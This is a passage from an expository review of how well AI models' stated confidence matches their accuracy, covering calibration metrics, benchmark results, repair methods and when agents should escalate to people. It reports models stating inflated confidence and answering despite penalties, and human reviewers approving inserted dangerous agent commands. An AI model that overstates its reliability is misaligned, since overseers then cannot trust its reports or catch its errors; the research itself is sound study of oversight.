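| 10,000 | $9.4 million |

Preparing double the necessary number of beds costs less than preparing half of it, and preparing triple costs the same as preparing half. But preparing Forecaster B's 10,000 beds is worse than preparing for only the mild outcome. If a missing bed costs $99,000 instead, preparing 500 beds has an expected cost of $24.9 million, and preparing 10,000 would be better.

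For this planner, the tendency of more capable models to raise the 90% quantile could be an improvement, as long as someone catches the absurd values. The population and the number of beds that staff could run are obvious upper limits, and an ordinary epidemic model provides another check with little extra work. A planner facing the $99,000 penalty should ask for the 99% quantile instead, since that is then the optimal level. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) notes that US officials collected hospitalization forecasts at 23 levels from 1% to 99% during the pandemic. None of the results above shows how well language models estimate the 99% quantile.

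A bank lending in a housing boom has the opposite problem. Suppose a house has a 70% chance of being worth $400,000 when the loan ends and a 30% chance of being worth $200,000. The bank loses 5 cents for each dollar it could have lent safely but didn't, and 45 cents for each dollar it lends beyond the house's final value. It should lend $200,000, the 10% quantile of the final value, at an expected cost of $7,000.

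Many lenders would instead lend a fixed share of an average forecast. At 80% of the true average price, the loan is $272,000 and the expected cost is $14,200. If a model exaggerates the boom by moving 20 percentage points of probability from $400,000 to $1 million, the average rises, which increases the loan to $368,000 and the expected cost to $23,800. The exaggeration doesn't change the 10% quantile, so a bank that bases its loan on that quantile loses nothing from it.

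That protection depends on the 10% quantile being accurate. Lee and colleagues report that in the game, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the stated 10% quantile at the longest ranges. If the bank's model put that quantile at $350,000, lending on it would cost $22,000, three times the minimum. A more capable model might not help, because in the May study capability was practically unrelated to how often outcomes fell below the 10% quantile. The bank would do better to cap its loans by assuming a fixed fall in prices, such as the worst in the local record, much as the Australian grid operator plans for the loss of its largest generator regardless of the forecast.

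## Percentage confidence in answers to questions

Many questions people ask a language model have no numerical answer, so the model cannot express its uncertainty as a range. In the most common test of a model's stated uncertainty, researchers therefore ask for an answer and the percentage probability that it is right. They call this percentage verbalized confidence. They then mark the answers as right or wrong and compare the percentages with the model's accuracy.

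### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of this comparison is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into groups (bins) by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%. If bin b holds n of the N answers,

ECE = sum over all bins of (n/N) × |average confidence in b − accuracy in b|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three percentages.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
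|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.075. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose another model rates half its answers at 85% and half at 95%, but is right on 95% of the first half and 85% of the second. Its ECE is 0.10 with bins 10 points wide, but 0 with bins 20 points wide, because both halves then fall in the same bin and their errors cancel. Real models are prone to this problem because they use few distinct percentages. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's percentages clustered at 90, 95 and 100, and that its ECE on a standard exam changed by up to about 13% of its value when the number of bins went from 10 to 20.

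Grouping answers by exact percentage doesn't help, because a tiny change in the stated percentages can then greatly change the expected calibration error (ECE). *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* gives the example of a model that always gets one question right and another wrong. If the model states 50% for both, its ECE is 0. If it states 49% for one and 51% for the other, its ECE is about 0.5.

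A more serious fault of ECE is that a model can get a perfect score without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table is right 76% of the time. If it stated 76% for every answer, its ECE would fall from 0.075 to 0, but a user couldn't tell from the stated confidence which answers to check. The Brier score would get worse, from 0.164 to 0.182. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It would fall from 0.72 to 0.5, the value for chance.

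Something close to this happens in practice. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several ways of scoring more than 10,000 answers from a small Google model, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions. They split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between answers with different stated confidence. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and was about 0.16 here.

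| Source of the confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated by the model | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 |
| Overall accuracy, stated every time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The stated percentages had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the classifier, but the model used only eight different values, and they barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The classifier's faults are easier to fix. Removing all the calibration error while keeping the resolution would lower the classifier's Brier score to about 0.09, but would leave the score for the stated percentages near 0.15.

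A test on research mathematics found the opposite combination, very poor calibration with a useful ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. After they removed flawed and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

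Yet the model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician who used the ratings only to rank the problems, and started with the highest, would have saved effort. The AUROC was 0.714, though with only nine successes its margin of error is about 0.2 either way. Letting the model choose the problems probably made the overconfidence worse, because a model that picks problems it rates highly will tend to pick ones it has overrated.

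### ConfidenceBench

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. A quarter required precise calculations, a quarter asked for particular words in well-known books, and a quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

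The main measure was the Brier score. The last column of the table gives the score each model would have had if it had stated its accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with a constant percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
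| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. The two models' Brier scores are effectively tied, since the difference disappears in rounding and is smaller than the variation between runs. The case for Claude is that it matched Gemini's score despite being less accurate. Claude's percentages cut its Brier score by 43% compared with giving the same percentage for every answer, while Gemini's cut its score by 28% and the volunteer's by half.

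Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for choosing an option at random and stating 25% each time. Random guessing scores well partly because the guesses are usually wrong and the stated confidence is low. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five, but its percentages were still more informative than giving the same percentage for every answer. Those of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, were much worse than a constant percentage, and nearly all of them were either near 25% or above 80%.

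More recent models also differ a great deal in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models working as research agents. In the easier condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers at least 90% confidence, with an average of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Its confidence was less reliable just below 90%, where it gave 20 answers an average confidence of 86% and got 13 (65%) right.

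### Hard questions, easy questions and LifeEval

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that subtracting a fixed amount from models' stated confidence to correct for overconfidence would often make it less accurate. The study tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions, using an analysis plan registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were most overconfident on the hardest tests and underconfident on the easiest, a pattern psychologists had found in people in the 1970s.

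On 86 logic questions from a law school entrance exam, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated an average confidence of 81% and got 42% right, while OpenAI's o3 stated 82% and got 97% right. Nearly the same stated confidence therefore corresponded to very different accuracy. Subtracting nine points from both models' figures would have brought Claude's closer to its actual accuracy but moved o3's further away.

Comparisons between tests have a weakness, which is that law school logic and school science differ in more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty alone. They tell a model that an American man, say, has lived to at least 25, and ask it to guess his age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The right probability can be computed from official US life tables, which give the chance q of dying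 at each age for someone who reaches it. For a guess k and a margin of r years,

probability = sum of S × q over all ages from k − r to k + r

where S is the chance of surviving from the person's current age to the age in question. Take someone aged 90 with a 20% chance of dying at 90, then 25% at 91 and 30% at 92 for those who get that far. The chances of dying at these ages are 20%, 0.8 × 25% = 20%, and 0.8 × 0.75 × 30% = 18%. A guess of 91 with a margin of one year should therefore come with a confidence of 58%.

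The researcher knows beforehand how hard each question is and compares each stated percentage with the exact probability instead of a single right or wrong answer, which removes most of the noise from the test. With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, it averaged 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

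The averages hide a large difference between reasoning models and ordinary chat models. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average confidence of 53.5% and an average true probability of 54.2%. The six chat models had an average confidence of 66.5%, but the average true probability was 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged about 80% and hardly changed with difficulty.

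Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. About 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 showed strong signs of this in their written reasoning, but almost none of the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 did. Both Claude models still had a lower ECE than every chat model, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

### What the stated percentage reflects

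A model might state an inaccurate percentage because it contains no information about how likely it is to be right, or because its stated percentage doesn't reflect the information it contains. Miao and Ungar argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). They studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts. They then fitted two probes, which are simple formulas that make predictions from a model's internal activity. The first predicts the model's success rate on a question, and the second predicts the percentage it states.

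In one model, the first probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though nobody had asked the model about confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible internal activity, so Miao and Ungar could compare the two probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04. Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions for each signal, because perpendicular probes can still give related predictions. These groups were about as far apart as random ones.

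With a different way of finding the directions, the similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it rated its confidence and solved the problem in one reply. Miao and Ungar conclude that reasoning contaminates the rating. However, their published prompt for the combined task asks for the rating first, so reasoning the model has already written can't be the cause. The result is still a reason to try asking for confidence separately.

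If this account is right, some errors that a model repeats with 95% confidence could be detected from its internal activations. But the first probe was trained on questions with known answers, so it may have learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong, and it might not work on new kinds.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this directly. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering. The correlation between confidence and accuracy on test questions rose from 0.04 to 0.73. To find out what the models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared their confidence with the consistency of their answers. If a model gives probability p to each of M options,

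consistency = 1 + (sum of p × ln p) / ln M

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it always picks the same option. A model that gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 1%.

In general, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely a model's confidence followed consistency. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, one model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test covered specialties missing from the training data, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence also switched to tracking consistency on science and medical questions.

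Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy on unfamiliar questions, because a competent model that always gives the same answer is usually right. It fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. The trained models reported high confidence on many questions that they reliably got wrong, and in the medical example the model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing. These models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger ones may do better. But *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the confidence that models state without special training.

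The two studies are compatible if a model's internal signal of accuracy is largely a record of how it has done on similar questions. In that case, another model should be able to learn the record just as well, and *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that one could. A version of Llama trained to predict whether its own answers would be right succeeded 69.35% of the time, and a version of Qwen trained to predict whether Llama's answers would be right succeeded 69.0% of the time.

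### Rescaling, resampling and retraining

The cheapest repair is to rescale the percentages using past answers that someone has marked. Platt scaling, a common method, first converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then fits two numbers a and b:

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

If the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a stated 95% becomes 73% and a stated 80% becomes 55%. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never goes down as stated confidence rises.

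Rescaling can work very well. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression lowered one model's ECE from 0.322 to 0.038 on one dataset, but only from 0.291 to 0.160 on another. It slightly raised the ECE on a third, where the model was already well calibrated. *Pinocchio* (2026) found that 100 marked answers were enough for a substantial improvement.

But Platt scaling with a positive a can't improve the ranking of answers by confidence, because it keeps them in the same order. If a model states 98% for every answer, scaling would change every figure to 81%. The correction also may not transfer to other subjects or models, as *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found for confidence based on token probabilities. The marked answers used to fit it should therefore come from the user's own field, and ideally from questions of similar difficulty.

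Repeated sampling, in which the user asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree, can add new information. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that agreement and stated confidence together ranked answers better than either did alone. However, each additional sample requires more computation, and agreement measures consistency, so like the trained models' confidence, it can miss errors that a model makes consistently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that all the samples agreed on four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of another's eight, though these counts are very small.

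The third repair is to retrain the model with a proper score as its reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examine a method called RLCR. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence,

reward = z − (c − z)²

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore gets more reward by reporting its confidence honestly and by finding answers that are more likely to be right. It gets no reward for deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

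In practice the training stalls because the model learns only from the percentages it states, and before training fewer than 5% of its answers had a confidence below 50%. A percentage that the model almost never states gets almost no reinforcement, even if it would earn a better reward. Wang and colleagues added a preliminary stage, CalibSFT, which trains the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. The target for each example is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the result of that attempt (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, the target is 70% for its right answers and 20% for its wrong ones, so the average target over all its attempts is still 40%.

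The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model trained on mathematics. The other tasks include trivia and reading questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
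| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Unlike rescaling, this training improved the ranking as well as the calibration. It helped much less on unfamiliar tasks, where even the best version had an ECE of 0.182. A user would still need to rescale its percentages on those tasks.

To correct the stated percentages more directly, Miao and Ungar used the first probe to estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly, then altered the model's internal activity until its stated percentage matched that estimate. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of closed models don't have.

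Most users can only adjust a model's stated confidence to match its overall accuracy, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Neither method will reveal an error that the model makes confidently every time, so users also need a record of its accuracy by topic. If a model has been wrong on half of a hospital's past questions about drug interactions, the hospital should give little weight to a stated confidence of 95% on the next one, however often the model repeats it.

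## AI agents choosing between acting and asking a person

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks itself, such as processing loan applications or running commands on a computer. Before each step, it can go ahead or ask a person. If it asks too rarely, its mistakes take effect before anyone sees them, but asking too often saves the person little work. The right balance depends on how likely the agent is to be right, so errors in its confidence lead to bad decisions about when to ask.

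### The escalation threshold

Researchers call handing a decision to a person escalation. Suppose it costs an amount c, mostly in the person's time, and a wrong action costs R times as much. If the agent has probability p of being right and the person always is, then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × R × c

cost of asking = c

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × R is below 1, so the agent should act only if

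p > 1 − 1/R

The threshold is 75% for R = 4, 90% for R = 10 and 99% for R = 100. The ratio of two costs determines this probability, just as it determines the wind producer's cost-optimal quantile.

An agent that overstates its chance of being right by 10 points states 75% when the true figure is 65%, so a 75% threshold for acting is effectively 65%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the agent overstates or understates its chance. Suppose asking costs $10 and the agent's true chance of being right is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The table shows the expected cost of 1,000 decisions.

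| | A wrong action costs $40 (R = 4) | A wrong action costs $200 (R = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate confidence | $7,500 | $9,500 |
| Overstated by 10 points | $7,900 | $11,500 |
| Understated by 10 points | $7,900 | $10,000 |
| Always asks | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Never asks | $10,000 | $50,000 |

At R = 4, the overconfident agent acts when it should ask on the 200 decisions where its true chance of being right is between 65% and 75%. Acting on these costs an average of $2 more per decision than asking, because they are close calls. At R = 20, the same bias makes using the agent more expensive than having a person make every decision.

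### Separating confidence from caution

An agent that seldom asks a person may overestimate its accuracy, or it may require too little confidence before acting. These faults need different remedies but produce the same behavior. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju designed a test to tell them apart, using eight models and four sets of recorded human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

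In the main version, the prompt included a hint with a known accuracy, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied this figure and plotted how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold. They then removed the hint and used the same line to estimate the accuracy implied by the model's escalation rate.

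For example, suppose a model escalates 60% of cases when the hint is 70% accurate and 20% when it is 90% accurate. A straight line through these two points crosses 50% escalation at an accuracy of 75%, which is the model's threshold. If the model escalates 30% of cases without a hint, it behaves as if its accuracy were 85%. If it is actually right 78% of the time, it is overconfident by 7 percentage points.

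The next table gives the thresholds, along with the value of R for which each would be correct.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio R |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

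The prompts here didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds is a mistake in itself, but a company can't guess which threshold a model will use. Those of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano differ by 38 points, even though both models come from the same developer. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its accuracy were perfect.

Without the hint, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Confidence and caution were largely unrelated. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, the highest figure, but still often escalated to a person because its threshold for acting alone was so high.

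GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an assumed accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its assumed accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. If it had applied the correct threshold for R = 4, it would have escalated all of those loan applications, and acted on those comments whenever its true chance of being right exceeded 48%. Correcting its average error of 2 points would not have fixed either problem.

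These estimates are rough. Some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased, which a straight line can't capture. The method also assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, but the missing hint might itself make a model more likely to escalate.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence from its token probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. This confidence predicted the model's abstentions far better than the difficulty of the question did. The implicit threshold for answering was about 77% confidence, but it was soft, since 10 extra points of confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and answered 69% of the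 rest correctly, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question.

They also altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise or lower its confidence. This moved its abstention rate between 7% and 66.5%, mostly by changing its confidence rather than its threshold. This is good evidence that confidence helps cause the decision. The percentage a model writes out may be less independent of the decision. On one set of questions, Kumaran found that Gemma 3's stated confidence differed greatly between questions it answered and questions it declined, but hardly at all between right and wrong answers.

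### Telling a model the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tested whether two models could apply a given cost ratio. They kept the hint and added a sentence saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. The correct choice was to escalate when the hint's accuracy was below 75% and to act when it was above.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
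| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved only when it was given the costs and could reason about them. Reasoning without the costs made its predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less, which cancelled the benefit. Even in the best result, about one choice in eight was wrong on a problem that takes one multiplication. The percentages count acting at 74% the same as acting at 55%, so they don't show how serious the errors were.

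The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on worked examples that used the accuracy in the hint to find the error rate, multiplied it by R and compared the result with 1. The training covered six values of R from 2 to 50 and left out the film data. The model then made the correct choice in 100% of cases on nearly every test, including the one with film data.

Without the hint, the figure fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing a value between 75% and 85%. The training had taught it to use an estimate of its accuracy but not how to make one. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because at R = 50 a made-up accuracy of 80% gives the right choice unless the true accuracy is above 98%. At R = 4, where the accuracy matters most, the model was correct only 48% to 68% of the time.

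### Scoring that allows "I don't know"

Developers could instead reward good decisions about when to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests do the opposite. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model always did better by guessing. They propose that each question state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

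p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the second figure as 2.) This is the escalation rule in another form. Abstaining instead of being right costs 1 point, and being wrong instead of right costs 1 + 3 = 4 points, so a target of 75% corresponds to R = 4.

A tester can check whether a model answers only when it should, without asking it for a percentage, by penalizing wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. All four were right on less than 75% of the questions they answered when the penalty was 3, and less than 90% when it was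 9. In both cases they scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less response to penalties in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 points, and models still answered almost every question. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made practically no difference.

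*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a prompting method, had more success by offering a reward for abstaining. It asks the model for its confidence, announces payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and adds five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p), which is higher than the payoff for abstaining when p is above 70%.

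To check that the model wasn't just skipping more questions, Zong and colleagues made it give a best guess after each abstention, then counted the errors it had avoided and the right answers it had withheld. On questions about obscure facts, I-CALM reduced the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%. The model withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right.

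Under the announced payoffs, GPT-5 mini's average score rose from about −0.05 to 0.34, still below the 0.40 it would have scored by abstaining every time. The method improved the model's choice of which questions to answer, but the model still got only 64% of those right, below the 70% needed for answering to score as well as abstaining.

Changing the payoffs showed that the model was not calculating a threshold. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moved the correct threshold from 70% to over 99%, but the model still withheld about 48% of its errors. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 increased that share to 78%. This may help explain why the models tested by Kalai and colleagues, which were offered credit for abstaining, adjusted more than models that faced only a growing penalty. It can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues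 got similar results in a small test with penalties.

### Who should set the threshold

The people who bear the consequences of an agent's choice should decide how much each consequence matters, so there is a strong case for leaving the threshold to software around the model. Software applies the same rule every time, and the rule doesn't change when a developer releases a new version of the model. Wang and colleagues tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by having a program abstain whenever a model's stated confidence was below the correct threshold. The scores below are averages for penalties of 10 or more, scaled by the size of the penalty.

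| Model | Model decides | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The program did better for all ten models tested, but abstaining every time would have scored higher still, at 0. With penalties this high, the confidence threshold for answering is at least 91%, and the models' stated confidence was much too high. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89%, with an expected calibration error of about 0.50. GPT-5-nano's score came close to 0, probably because its stated confidence averaged only 51%, so the program rarely let it answer.

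Software therefore needs a record of outcomes as well as the cost ratio. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes such a system for content moderation. It calculates the cost of review from the reviewers' time and hourly pay, then chooses the threshold using examples kept out of training. Choosing the threshold this way also allows for miscalibration. For example, if decisions with a score of 90% are right only 75% of the time, the lowest-cost threshold at R = 4 will be a score of 90%.

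The main argument for leaving the decision to the model is that the harm a mistake would do varies between actions, and the model has the context to judge it. Uploading code is routine if the destination is private and a leak if it is public. A fixed R for every upload would be wrong in both cases. But an organisation can set a different R for each kind of action and use a separate program to check which kind applies. The agent then supplies only a probability, which the organisation can test against outcomes.

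A stated probability should apply to something a person can act on. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) split answers into separate claims and rate confidence in each one, so that a reviewer can check only the doubtful claims. With GPT-4o, the calibration error was 0.006 on trivia but 0.412 on questions built around common misconceptions. A confidence threshold tuned on the trivia would have accepted many answers that repeated those misconceptions.

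### When the person makes mistakes too

The rule so far assumes that the person is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one, and the same reasoning applies to people. If the helper is right with probability q, asking costs c plus a (1 − q) chance of an error. The agent should then act if

p > q − 1/R

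When R = 4, the threshold falls from 75% if the person is always right to 65% if they are right 90% of the time. Here, q is the person's accuracy on the cases the agent sends them, which may be well below their usual accuracy if people and models find the same cases hard.

Many agents ask a person only to approve an action they have already chosen, so the value of asking depends on how often the reviewer stops a bad action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with 1,053 paid testers using the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

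If a reviewer stops a share d of bad actions and never blocks a good one, asking reduces the expected cost of errors by (1 − p) × d × R × c. It is worth the cost c only if

p < 1 − 1/(d × R)

If a reviewer stops 13.6% of bad actions, asking can be worthwhile only if an error is more than seven times as bad as having to ask. If an error is 100 times as bad, asking a perfect reviewer is worthwhile whenever the agent's confidence in its action is below 99%. That threshold falls to 94% for a reviewer who stops 17% of bad actions and 80% for one who stops 5%.

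Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approval requests with its automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than real users would. Still, real users approve 97% of such requests. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to a stream of small ones.

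Each question therefore makes the person less likely to catch the next error, an effect that a fixed threshold for asking does not take into account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation", gives the example of reviewers who approve repeated requests by reflex, and warns that it can set in long before any failure reveals it.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to account for how many cases it has already passed to an expert. One of the simulated experts starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% and then declines towards 70%. By Shaikh's formula with R = 4, the agent's threshold should fall from 75% at the expert's peak to 45% as the expert's accuracy nears 70%. With the same share of cases sent to experts, the system made more correct decisions than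 methods that assume constant human accuracy. But the experts were simulated and the task was classifying images, so the size of the benefit for real reviewers is unknown.

An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch bad actions by occasionally inserting a harmless test case with a known answer, much as Anthropic did. If they miss most of the bad actions, lowering the agent's threshold for acting without asking saves their time but doesn't prevent the errors. For actions where a mistake would cause serious harm, it would be better to send reviewers fewer cases, add an independent check, or not let the agent take those actions at all.

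## Doctors using an AI's stated confidence

A doctor who consults an AI normally makes the final decision. If the AI puts the chance of a serious illness at 12%, the doctor must decide whether to order a test or send the patient home. Missing the illness is usually far worse than testing a healthy person, so it often makes sense to test even when illness is unlikely. Small errors in the stated probability therefore matter, because a test may be needed at 12% but not at 6%.

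### Net benefit

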